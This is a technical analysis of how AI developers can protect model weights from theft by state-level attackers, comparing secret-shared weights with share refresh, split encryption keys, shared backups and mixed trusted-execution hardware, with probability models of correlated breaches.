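Suppose the hosts draw slopes of 3, 11 and 8. All the sums below wrap around at 17.

| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From host 1's line | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| From host 2's line | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| From host 3's line | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| Total to add | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Old share | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| **New share** | **3** | **14** | **8** |

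The hosts have added zero to the weight, so it is still 9. We can check this from the new shares of hosts 1 and 2. The line rises by 11 from host 1 to host 2, so going back one step from host 1's share of 3 gives 3 − 11 = −8, which is 9 on the clock.

Suppose an attacker steals host 1's share, 15, before the refresh and host 2's share, 14, after it. A line through those two points has height 16 at x = 0, which is the wrong weight. The attacker can't correct the error, because every candidate weight still fits the two numbers equally well.

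Shares from one period are useless in the next, as Amir Herzberg (1995) explained to a mailing list, so the attacker has to breach *k* hosts within one period. A host that the attacker controls during a refresh counts as breached in both periods, because the attacker can read both the old share and the new one.

How much refreshing the shares helps depends on how long the weights need protecting. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each month of breaching any given host, that breaches are independent, and that the attacker copies the share and leaves. Over five years, the chance of collecting two matching shares out of three is about 43 per cent if the hosts never refresh them, 17 per cent if they do so once a year and 1.8 per cent if they do so every month. A single site with the same monthly risk would have a 45 per cent chance of being breached, so splitting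 the weights without refreshing the shares would hardly help.

### What refresh costs

Cryptographers designed these secret-sharing protocols for keys of a few dozen bytes. Model weights are tens of billions of times larger, and the hosts have to refresh their shares of every weight.

For a 1-terabyte model, each share is about a terabyte, and so is each list of numbers one host sends another. With three hosts, each sends two terabytes and receives two, for a total of six. This would take about four and a half hours if each host had a one-gigabit-per-second line that can send and receive at the same time, and less than half an hour with ten-gigabit lines. With *n* hosts the total is about *n*(*n* − 1) terabytes, so five hosts would exchange 20. This is a modest load for a data centre if the exchange happens once a month.

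In an emergency, the hours a refresh takes matter more, because an attacker already inside a second host could copy its share over the slower line in a little over two hours, before the refresh finished.

The refresh traffic also exceeds output caps. Two terabytes a month is 40 times the 50 gigabytes that RAND would allow out of an isolated network. A host could keep a dedicated line for refreshes, but that line would have enough capacity for a thief to copy out a share, and defenders would have to make sure it connected only to the other hosts.

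When the threshold is two, the hosts can avoid most of this traffic if each sends the others a random 32-byte seed, which all of them expand into the same long list of slopes. The seeds reveal nothing extra to the receiving hosts, which could have calculated the slopes from the heights anyway. This cuts the traffic from six terabytes to about 200 bytes. But an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed, so the secrecy of the refresh would depend on the strength of the cipher that expands the seeds. Higher thresholds need a more elaborate arrangement of seeds.

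### What refresh cannot do

Refresh changes the shares but not the weights. Once an attacker has *k* shares from the same period, it can rebuild the model, and no later refresh can stop it. The biggest difference between weights and the keys that secret sharing was meant for is that a developer can't cancel a stolen model, whereas the owner of a stolen key can cancel it and issue another.

Refreshing the shares also does little against an attacker who stays. A state-level team could break into all three hosts over a year or two, take nothing, and then copy all the shares on the same night. If intruders typically keep their access for a year, monthly refreshes protect the weights no better against them than yearly refreshes would against attackers who leave at once. The hosts would also have to try to remove intruders at each refresh, for example by reinstalling every machine from a clean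 copy. That is a lot of work, and an attacker who has tampered with the hardware may still keep access.

The hosts must also delete every copy of their old shares. Data centres routinely make backups, and an old share on a forgotten backup disk is as useful to a thief as it was the day the host made it. A sensible host would encrypt each period's share with a separate key and destroy that key at the next refresh. Like the seeds, this makes security depend on a cipher rather than a mathematical guarantee.

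### Unlimited computing power

In 2026 the guarantee that shares stay secret against unlimited computing power became more than a theoretical nicety.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes weaknesses that the company's researchers found in two cryptographic algorithms using an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. The first algorithm was HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that had survived two years of expert review. In 60 hours, the model found an attack that cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The second was a weakened version of AES, the cipher that most organisations use to encrypt stored data. The model made the best known attack on this weakened version 200 to 800 times faster.

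On 2 December, the NSA (2026) warned about "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged operators of sensitive government systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand attacks by quantum computers. It added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

Two kinds of cryptography are in very different condition, and a supporter of splitting would be conflating them by concluding that encryption is failing and that developers should rely on shares instead.

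A developer would encrypt weights on a disk with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. Public-key systems let two parties who have never met agree on a key, or let one check the other's signature. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some Notes about Anthropic's New Results* (2026) that designers make symmetric ciphers deliberately messy, which leaves little structure for an attacker to exploit, whereas public-key systems need a neat mathematical problem that is easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse. Only a handful of such problems are known, and too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

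The AES result fits this account. It applies to 7 rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher uses 10 to 14, and it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ inputs that the attacker chooses. A 1-terabyte weights file fills only about 2³⁶ AES blocks, and a thief who steals the encrypted file didn't choose any of them. Less studied ciphers may be more fragile. Anthropic reports that the same model can break 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA in under an hour on a desktop computer.

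The NSA named no broken algorithm in its announcement. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred the likely candidate from the list of systems that the agency told operators to look for. He thinks 256-bit elliptic curves, a public-key method that protects much of the internet's traffic, are broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA has not confirmed this. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, also takes the warning to concern public-key systems. He stresses that the agencies involved said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

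For weights in storage, the discoveries of 2026 add only a little to the case for sharing, because a state is much more likely to steal the key to an encrypted model than to break AES. A split design helps the defender because no host has a key worth stealing, which would be just as true if AES were perfect. The developer could get much the same benefit by encrypting the weights and splitting only the key. Secret sharing's absolute guarantee is most useful to archives that must keep records secret for a century. A model will probably lose its value long before that, although anyone who expects AI to keep improving at cryptanalysis has some reason to want the extra margin.

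### The links between hosts

The NSA's warning applies more directly to the network links between hosts, where it is a reason against splitting the weights. Hosts usually protect a link by agreeing on a key with a public-key method, then encrypting the data with a symmetric cipher. An attacker who can break the public-key step can read all the encrypted data, including traffic recorded years earlier.

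In the refresh example, the attacker holds host 1's old share, 15, and host 2's new share, 14, which are useless together. But if it also recorded the messages between the hosts and can now decrypt them, it can recover host 2's old share. The messages show that host 1 sent 6 to host 2, and host 3 sent 16. Host 2's contribution to itself never crossed the network, but host 2 sent 11 to host 1, so the attacker can infer that the slope is 11 and the missing contribution is 5. The three contributions total 27, or 10 on the clock. Subtracting 10 from 14 gives host 2's old share, 4, and with 15 and 4 the attacker can work out that the weight is 9.

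If the developer sent the original shares over such links, the attacker could reconstruct the weights by decrypting two of the transfers, without breaching any host.

One of several ways developers can fix this is to use post-quantum methods on the links. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said after the warning that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and Valsorda advises moving links to a combination of the old and new methods. But the new methods have had less scrutiny, which is why Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice.

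A split design can more easily avoid relying on public-key methods to keep traffic secret, because three hosts have only three links between them. Couriers can deliver symmetric keys for those links along with the original shares on disks. To keep secret sharing's guarantee against an attacker with unlimited computing power, the couriers would have to bring as much random data as the hosts will send, which is six terabytes for each full refresh. That fits on a few portable drives, but someone has to guard them in transit.

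A hardened site has this problem too, because it relies on digital signatures to decide which code may run and on signed statements from its processors. The NSA warns that the signatures built into firmware and hardware may be difficult to replace during a device's lifetime. An attacker who could forge a signature might get its own software into the most protected part of the site, or into every host that uses the same equipment.

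### Changing the pieces of a running model

Hosts can't compute on secret shares without MPC, which is slow. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) at Pluralis Research tried to get some of the benefit of refresh for a model in use. They too are concerned with a different thief, in their case a participant in the training. They want strangers to train a model together over the internet and share the income, which is impossible if any participant can steal the weights.

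In ordinary sharding, each participant holds a few consecutive layers, so a participant who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names could eventually collect every layer. To prevent this, Long and colleagues keep changing the layers so that those collected at different times don't work together.

In a toy model with two layers, the first layer multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies by 4, so the model multiplies by 12. The participants pick a random number, say 2. They multiply the first layer's weight by 2 and divide the second's by 2, which gives 6 and 2, so the model still multiplies by 12. Later they pick 5, and the weights become 30 and 0.4. An attacker who copied the first layer when its weight was 6 and the second when its weight was 0.4 has a model that multiplies by 2.4 instead of 12.

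With single numbers, the attacker could find the missing factor by trial and error. A real model uses matrices, which are large grids of numbers. In the Llama model that the researchers tested, the signal passing between layers has 2,048 components, so the missing factor is a matrix of about 4 million numbers. The participants discard each random matrix after applying it. To join layers copied at different times, the attacker would need the product of all the matrices applied between those times.

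Some of the experiments tested whether the changes harm the model. After 10,000 changes, two small models with 0.5 billion and about 1 billion weights predicted text as well as before, as long as each participant kept a high-precision copy on disk. Without that copy, rounding errors eventually ruined the models at the 16-bit precision that developers normally use. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to response time, 0.1 per cent to network traffic and 10 per cent to memory use. In training runs with GPT-2-family models, using one type of matrix left the results practically unchanged and added 1.6 per cent to training time.

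Long and colleagues also tested what a thief could do with mismatched layers. They assembled a Llama model from such layers, and at first it predicted text no better than an untrained one. Retraining it to a set standard took about 60 per cent of the computing needed to reach that standard from scratch.

| | Ordinary shards | Unextractable Protocol Models | Secret shares with refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
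| What one host holds | Working layers | Working layers that fit only neighbours from about the same moment | Random numbers |
| What the attacker must collect | Every layer, at any time | Every layer, within about three changes | *k* shares from one period |
| Pieces from different times | Give the whole model | Save about 40% of training in tests | Give nothing |
| Basis for the guarantee | None | Experiments on small models | Mathematical proof |
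| Can the model run while split? | Yes | Yes, slightly slower | Only with MPC |

When the machines belong to volunteers on the internet, an attacker would find it hard to collect every layer within three changes. If an attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the machines, and the model is cut into 10 stages with 10 copies of each, Long and colleagues' formula gives a less than one-in-a-million chance of success even after a billion changes. But the formula assumes that the system assigns machines at random and that the attacker holds few of them. If a developer divided its model among four known companies, a state with a foothold in all four could take its time copying the layers and correct for the changes it observed. The scheme also requires every piece, with no lower threshold, and the spare copies that guard against failure give the attacker more places to steal each one.

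The 60 per cent figure is also less reassuring against a state. Sixty per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites for GPT-4 is about $47 million, which a government could easily pay. Stealing the pieces would save it little, which may be deterrent enough, but only if there is no cheaper way to repair the model. There is one if the attacker can see the same text pass through the model both times. The attacker can then use ordinary algebra to calculate the missing matrix from the signals between the layers, at almost no cost. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent. But a state that had breached the hosts of a public chatbot could pose as a paying customer and send it the same few thousand words both times.

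## Designs that combine hardened sites with split control

A developer can combine the two designs by keeping running weights whole at a hardened site and splitting either the key that decrypts them or the copies that nobody is running, which are easier to split. It can also put each share in a different make of trusted execution environment, so that a flaw in one company's processors exposes only one share.

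| Design | To steal an idle model, an attacker must breach | To steal a running model, an attacker must breach |
|---|---|---|
| Split key: encrypted weights at one site, key divided among several parties | The site's storage and *k* key-holders | The site |
| Shared backups: live copies at a hardened site, all other copies as secret shares | *k* backup hosts | The site, or *k* backup hosts |
| Mixed processors: each share in a different make of trusted execution environment | *k* hosts, each with a different processor | Wherever the machines put the weights together |

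### Splitting the key instead of the weights

The AES cipher can encrypt a terabyte of weights with a 32-byte key. In this design, the developer keeps the encrypted weights on disks at one site and uses Shamir's scheme to split the key among, say, its own security team, an outside auditor and a second company. Any two of them can rebuild the key. Because the key is so short, refreshing the shares takes about 200 bytes of traffic between the three parties, compared with six terabytes if the weights themselves were split.

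Starting the model takes four steps:

1. The site's processors set up a protected area and produce a signed statement of what hardware and software they are running.
2. Each key-holder checks this statement for itself, and several people there approve the release.
3. Each key-holder encrypts its share so that only the protected area can read it, and sends it.
4. Software in the protected area combines two shares into the key, decrypts the weights and loads them.

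The hardware for this exists. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system of Intel processors and Nvidia chips. The Nvidia chips release their session keys only after the signed statements pass the check. The weights are then encrypted in memory and on the links between chips.

Once the model is running, the key-holders no longer protect it. The complete weights are at one site, protected only by the site's hardening and its trusted execution environments, so an attacker who defeats the chips' security or takes over the approved software gets all of them.

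At shutdown, the software wipes the weights and the key from memory, leaving only encrypted data. But an attacker who copied the key while the model was running can still decrypt any copy of the encrypted weights they have, even if the key-holders refuse every later request. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key helps only if the attacker hasn't already taken the old files.

Splitting the key is most useful against someone who steals or seizes disks, or who works on the storage team and has no access to running models. It also lets the developer make encrypted copies unreadable, even ones it has lost track of. If two of the three key-holders delete their shares and nobody has kept the whole key, nobody can decrypt the weights, including a thief who took the encrypted files years earlier.

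The drawback is that a key is small enough to slip past an output cap. Under RAND's level 4 cap, a 1-terabyte model would take 20 years to leave the site, but a 32-byte key would take a fiftieth of a second. Output caps therefore don't protect key-holders. They do protect encrypted weights, and more effectively than the unencrypted weights of a running model, because encrypted data, like a secret share, can't be compressed. A site should still apply its cap to encrypted files instead of treating them as harmless.

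How well the split works also depends on how often the site needs the key. A research site that starts a model once a month can ask each key-holder to send someone. A large public service restarts machines at all hours, so its key-holders would have to answer requests without a person checking them. Otherwise the site would have to keep the key between restarts, which defeats the purpose of splitting it.

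### Whether key-holders can tell who is asking

The key-holders also need to know they are sending their shares to the right machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol for connecting to a trusted execution environment and checking that it is genuine. The researchers found that an attacker can divert the connection, so a customer checks a genuine machine but sends its data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the affected products.

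If all three organisations holding key shares used this protocol, they would rely on the same evidence, so an attacker might collect every share with one trick, without breaking into any of them. Splitting the key would then give little protection.

According to SC Media, the flaw arises because the protocol checks a server's software but not its location. A hardened site has an advantage over a rented cloud server here because the key-holders know which building the machines are in. They can use a dedicated line, or bring the shares in person and watch the machine start.

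### Sharing only the backups

A developer can instead secret-share only the copies of the weights that nobody is running. These include backups, old versions, snapshots saved during training, and finished models the developer has decided not to release. The live copy stays at the hardened site.

This adds a second way to steal a model that is in use, since an attacker can breach either the live site or *k* backup hosts. Suppose that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaching each facility and that breaches are independent.

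| Where the copies are | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Live site, no backup | 10% |
| Live site, whole backup at a second site | 19% |
| Live site, backup in 2-of-3 shares | 12.5% |
| Live site, backup in 3-of-5 shares | 10.8% |

A developer that would never risk having only one copy of its model therefore does much better with shares than with a second whole copy. (An event that opened several hosts at once would make the shared backups look worse.)

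Splitting the weights into shares helps more once a model is retired. If the 10 per cent risk applied to each year, the chance of theft over three years would be 27 per cent for a model kept whole at the site. It would be about 15 per cent if the model were split into 2-of-3 shares at the end of the first year and the shares were refreshed yearly. The site would have to delete all its full copies when the model was split, including any forgotten backups.

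The developer could also encrypt its backups and split the key. This takes less storage, and an attacker must breach both the storage and the key-holders, as the table of designs shows. But the encrypted files don't expire, so a thief can copy them over several years and then needs only 32 bytes from each of two key-holders. With secret-shared weights, the thief has to move large files out of two hosts before the next refresh.

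Output caps make that harder. If each host refreshes its share monthly and sends out at most 50 gigabytes a month, a thief who breaks into one host at a time can copy only a twentieth of a 1-terabyte share before the refresh makes the copy useless. At a threshold of two, the short seeds described earlier keep the refresh within the cap. An intruder who stayed inside two hosts at once could still copy a new twentieth of the model each month, by taking matching parts of both shares, and would have all of it in 20 months.

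Restoring a backup is the most dangerous moment, because a machine has to reassemble the weights. The developer should do this only inside the hardened site, even for routine tests of whether the backups work.

### Signal's use of three kinds of processor

The messaging service Signal put a mixed-processor system into use, though for a much smaller secret than a model.

*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes Signal's third-generation Secure Value Recovery system, SVR3. It was designed to let users who lost their phones recover the key to their messages without letting Signal or its cloud providers read that key. SVR3 divided the protection of each key among Intel's SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's and Nitro in Amazon's. Recovery required all three, so an attacker who breached two clouds and defeated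 the hardware protections in both still couldn't recover a key.

Each user also had a PIN. Testing a guess required an answer from each of the three clouds, and each cloud deleted its part after a fixed number of answers. If *n* clouds each give *u* answers and every guess uses *k* of them, an attacker gets at most *nu*/*k* guesses. With three clouds and a limit of ten answers each, that is 10 guesses at a threshold of 3 of 3 and 15 at 2 of 3. An attacker who fully breached all three clouds could get around the limit but would still have to search for the PIN. The holders of a split model key could likewise count releases and stop at an agreed number.

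Signal ran all three parts itself. This seems to conflict with a 2022 warning by Dauterman and Popa, two of the paper's co-authors, against having one organisation set up every server. Connell and colleagues explain that trustworthy outside organisations are hard to find and expensive, so they relied on users' phones instead. Each phone checked which program a server was running, and secrets could move to a new version of that program only through the phone. A corrupt Signal employee therefore couldn't install an update that read everyone's stored secrets.

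The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and recovering a key took about a third of a second. Signal rolled out part of the system to millions of users.

Signal then dropped SVR3. It removed an obsolete SVR3 field from its server code in January 2025, and Beeper's *Releases*, the change log for that messaging company's copy of Signal's code library, lists the complete removal of SVR3 support in March. Neither source gives a reason. The older SVR2 runs only on Intel SGX, according to Signal's documentation, *Secure Value Recovery Service v2/3*, and later entries in Beeper's *Releases* include updates to it. The cost of running three clouds may have contributed to the decision, but that is a guess. SVR3 shows that a company can build such a system at scale, but it is poor evidence that companies will keep running one.

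### Why a key is easier to protect than a model

Signal's secrets were small enough for the company to keep its whole database in protected memory and never write it to disk. Users rarely needed these secrets. When a user recovered a key, it appeared whole only on that user's phone, so a thief who broke into the phone got one person's messages.

A running model uses its weights for every token, and the machine that combines the shares holds the complete weights. Fetching the shares again each time is impractical because moving a 1-terabyte share over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes more than 13 minutes. Mixed processors are therefore much better suited to protecting the key in a split-key design, or weights in storage, than weights in use.

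Signal could also tolerate losing its copy. According to its documentation, it would rather discard every secret than expose one, and with a 3-of-3 threshold, the failure of a single cloud would have blocked recovery. But most users' phones still had the secret and could make a new backup. A developer whose model is still in use also has a working copy, so it can set a high threshold for its backups. If the shares are the only copy of a retired model, the developer needs a threshold that tolerates some losses, such as 3 of 5.

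### Attacks on the processors

Since autumn 2025, researchers have broken the main trusted execution environments several times. KU Leuven, which helped develop the Battering RAM attack, says the equipment costs under 50 euros. The attack affects all systems that use DDR4, an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025). A later attack, TEE.fail, also works on newer DDR5 servers and on chips from all three leading chipmakers, according to a press account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

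*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another physical attack on DDR5 servers. *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe software-only attacks on AMD processors.

| Attack | Products that failed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4 servers) | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's confidential computing (DDR5 servers) | About three minutes of physical access, plus control of the operating system |
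| DDRop | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5 servers) | One brief visit with $159 of parts, plus control of the host's software |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software |
| SKYFALL | AMD processors, including SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software |

AMD and Intel declined to treat the physical attacks of 2025 as flaws they had to fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both companies knew about DDRop before the researchers published it.

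According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's security model assumes that whoever physically hosts a machine won't tamper with it. But De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the technology is supposed to protect customers even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the servers. They add that someone could plant a device before delivery, or a government could compel access.

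Existing servers will probably stay vulnerable. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current processors encrypt memory, and says that a fix requires new hardware. DDRop exploits the lack of a check on whether data in memory is up to date. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the designers left out this check so that the protection could cover the large memory of a cloud server. A smaller, better-protected memory could hold a short key but not a frontier model.

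### What the attacks mean for one site and for several

The physical attacks strengthen the case for putting trusted execution environments inside a hardened site. The processors protect the weights from remote intruders and administrators, while guards and inspections keep people from tampering with the processors. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. RAND's level 5 rules on inspections and lone working would help. A state could still bypass several of the site's layers of protection at once by planting something during delivery or recruiting a technician who also controls the software.

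For a split key, forged attestation is a bigger worry than stolen memory. On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues made a machine running software of their choice pass attestation as a trusted one. A state wouldn't have to enter the hardened site to do this, because it could tamper with a server of its own. The key-holders should therefore accept only specific machines they have seen installed, and at least one key-holder should confirm each start-up without relying on the processor's attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* similarly argues that the place where such machines run matters and that attestation in the cloud isn't enough.

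If the hosts use processors from different makers, an attacker using *Mior* or *SKYFALL* could reach the share on the AMD machine but would need another method for Intel or Amazon hardware. Mixing processors helps less against physical attacks, because Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop each defeated both Intel and AMD products. A team that had prepared for one host would have most of what it needed for the next, though it would still have to get someone into both buildings.

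SVR3 shows how much the threshold matters. The same physical attacks have since broken two of its three processor types, SGX and SEV-SNP. None of the attacks in the table is reported to have broken the third, Amazon's Nitro, so an attacker who used them at Microsoft and Google would have recovered a 2-of-3 secret but not a 3-of-3 one. The lack of a reported break doesn't prove that Nitro is stronger, since researchers may have tested it less.

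A mixed design also depends on products that other companies can discontinue. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors but support existing machines into the early 2030s. Connell and colleagues warn that adopting a new type of enclave requires carefully working out what it does and doesn't protect against.

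### Whether combinations inherit both sets of weaknesses

A design that combines a hardened site with split control has all the weaknesses of each if the attacker can choose which part to attack, but not if the attacker must defeat both.

Suppose an idle model's encrypted weights are stored at one hardened site, and decrypting them requires two of three key-holders. If an attacker again has a 10 per cent chance of breaching each facility, and breaches are independent, it has a 2.8 per cent chance of breaching at least two key-holders and about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting both the key and the weights. Even if the attacker were certain to breach every key-holder, the risk would rise only to 10 per cent, the chance of breaching the site.

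The one exception is that the site now needs a way to receive shares from outside, which a fully isolated network would otherwise lack. The developer can keep this opening very small, because only a few dozen bytes have to come in, and a person could carry them on a card.

The objection is correct for secret-shared backups. In the earlier example, they raised the risk of theft from 10 to 12.5 per cent because they gave the attacker an extra route. But the alternatives also have risks. Without any backup, a fire could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a whole copy kept elsewhere would be much easier to steal than one split into shares.

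Combined designs also have the inconvenience of split control. If an auditor doesn't answer the phone during an outage, an engineer may be tempted to keep a spare copy of the key for next time, which would undo the split without others noticing. CIA staff took a similar shortcut when they shared administrator passwords.

Splitting a key or secret-sharing backups doesn't make a running model harder to steal, so these measures help little if a developer runs whole copies in many places. If ten live sites each had an independent 10 per cent risk of theft, the attacker would have a 65 per cent chance of getting the model, and splitting the keys to the sites' disks wouldn't change that. The developer would gain far more by cutting the number of live sites.

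## How correlation changes the arithmetic

In most of the examples so far, we have treated breaches of separate hosts as independent, meaning that getting into one host makes the next no easier or harder to breach. If the same weakness or skill lets an attacker into several hosts, we can no longer just multiply the chances of breaching each one.

A threshold specifies how many breached machines a system can survive, as *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) points out, but not how likely an attacker is to exceed that number. To estimate that, we need the chance *p* that the attacker breaches the hardened site over a set period, the chance *q* that it breaches a given host in the split design, and some measure of how strongly breaches of the hosts are correlated.

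Nobody knows these numbers for a state-level attacker, so every input in this section is illustrative. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the mathematics of equipment failure to deliberate attacks. They thought it close to impossible to extrapolate statistically to one-off attacks by hostile governments, but they still recommended calculating, because a statement such as "design A is safer than design B" can hold over a wide range of inputs. The useful results below are therefore the input values at which the better design changes.

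### Independent breaches

Suppose the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaching the hardened site (*p* = 0.10) and a 20 per cent chance of breaching each of the weaker outside hosts (*q* = 0.20).

In a 3-of-3 design, the attacker's chance of stealing the weights is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. That is less than a tenth of the risk at the hardened site, although each host is twice as likely to be breached.

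In a 2-of-3 design the attacker can succeed with any of three pairs of hosts, or with all three:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

This is slightly worse than the single site. The 2.8 per cent in the earlier split-key example assumed that each key-holder was as secure as the site. The table gives the risk for several thresholds, and the value of *q* above which the hardened site is safer.

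| Split design | Chance of theft at *q* = 0.20 | Break-even *q* against a site with *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 4.0% | 0.316 |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 0.196 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 0.464 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.247 |

A developer that picks 2-of-3 over 3-of-3 can lose one share and still recover the weights, but in this example it accepts 13 times the risk of theft. Speed may limit its choice, since the fastest MPC protocols work at a threshold of two.

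The break-even point also depends on how good the attacker is. The next table shows how many times easier each host can be to breach than the hardened site before the split design loses its advantage.

| Attacker's chance at the hardened site | 2-of-3 design | 3-of-3 design |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 times | 21.5 times |
| 10% | 2.0 times | 4.6 times |
| 30% | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | No easier | 1.6 times |

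A 2-of-3 design can tolerate weaker hosts when attackers rarely succeed anywhere. If an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at the hardened site, the design needs hosts as secure as the site to match it, and against a stronger attacker it needs hosts that are more secure. This is a problem for the split design because state-level attackers are the most likely to have an even chance or better.

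All these figures rely on independence, a common assumption in this kind of work. In *Distance-Security Tradeoffs for Repeaterless End-to-End QKD Networks*, for example, Chaudhary, Li Calsi and colleagues (2024) studied a network that keeps a key secret unless an attacker hacks several neighbouring relay stations. They began by assuming that each hack is independent, so the chance of hacking any particular *m* stations is the single-station chance raised to the power *m*. *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) describes the same assumption behind systems meant to keep working during an intrusion, and how it fails if the machines share a vulnerability.

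### Breaches with a common cause

A single event, such as the discovery of a flaw in software that every host runs, might open all the hosts at once. Let *c* be the chance of such a common-cause breach during the period. If none occurs, the attacker can still get into hosts separately, with a chance *r* at each. For an *n*-of-*n* design:

- Chance of breaching a given host: *q* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*
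- Chance of stealing the weights: *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*ⁿ

The second formula adds the probabilities of two ways the weights can be stolen. Either the common cause occurs and the attacker gets everything, or it doesn't and the attacker breaches all *n* hosts one by one.

To isolate the effect of correlation, we can keep each host's total risk at 20 per cent and change only how much of it comes from the common cause. With *c* = 0.05, the first formula gives *r* = 0.15 / 0.95 = 0.158, and the chance of theft with three hosts is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³, or about 0.054.

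| Common-cause risk *c* | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 5.4% | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

A common-cause risk of 5 per cent makes the 3-of-3 design almost seven times riskier than it would be if thefts from the hosts were independent. At 10 per cent, the design is no safer than the hardened site.

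Adding hosts can't push the risk below *c*. With *c* at 5 per cent, going from three hosts to five lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point, and going to a hundred would lower it by almost nothing more. Once a design has three or so hosts and needs all their shares, the comparison is essentially between *p* and *c*. The developer should then spend any further money on removing whatever the hosts have in common.

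Some common causes would compromise the hardened site too. If the site and all the hosts rely on the same processor and somebody breaks its security, that event counts towards both *p* and *c*, and gives the developer no reason to prefer either design. For *c* to exceed *p*, some events must compromise every host but not the site. This is quite possible, because a hardened site runs much less software and has more layers of defence.

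Correlation also removes much of the benefit of refreshing the shares. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, with a 1 per cent monthly risk at each host, monthly refreshes held the five-year risk to 1.8 per cent. If a tenth of each host's monthly risk comes from events that breach all three hosts at once, the five-year risk rises to 7.2 per cent, four times as high, because such an event gives the attacker all the shares before the next refresh.

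### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers had to solve this problem decades ago, because a reactor's safety depends on its backup pumps and generators not all failing together. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes several models of such failures. The simplest, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed fraction, β, of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group. It became the usual choice because the international safety standard IEC 61508 covers it, according to a literature review co-written by Punnekkat of Mälardalen University.

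In our terms, *c* = β*q*. If each host has a total risk of 20 per cent and a common-cause risk of 5 per cent, β is 0.25.

This gives a convenient rule. If a design needs all the shares and has enough hosts for separate breaches to matter little, it beats the hardened site when β*q* is less than *p*, or:

β < *p* / *q*

If each host is twice as easy to breach as the single site, the split design is safer only when shared causes account for less than about half of the risk at each host. If each host is five times as easy to breach, the limit is about a fifth. If each host is as secure as the site, the split design is at least as safe, however strongly the breaches are correlated, because stealing the weights requires breaching every host.

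The model slightly overestimates the risk, since a shared cause doesn't always disable every component. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide says the model's results are reasonably accurate for groups of up to three or four components and too high for larger groups. Most plausible split designs have no more than three or four components.

A more detailed version, the multiple Greek letter model, adds a parameter γ for the chance that a cause shared by two components extends to a third. This matters when the threshold is below the number of hosts. Suppose three hosts have *q* = 0.20 and β = 0.25, and half of the shared risk at each host comes from causes that affect all three (γ = 0.5) and half from causes that affect only two. A shared cause alone then exposes the weights 2.5 per cent of the time in a 3-of-3 design and 6.25 per cent of the time in a 2-of-3 design, where a cause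 that compromises any two hosts is enough.

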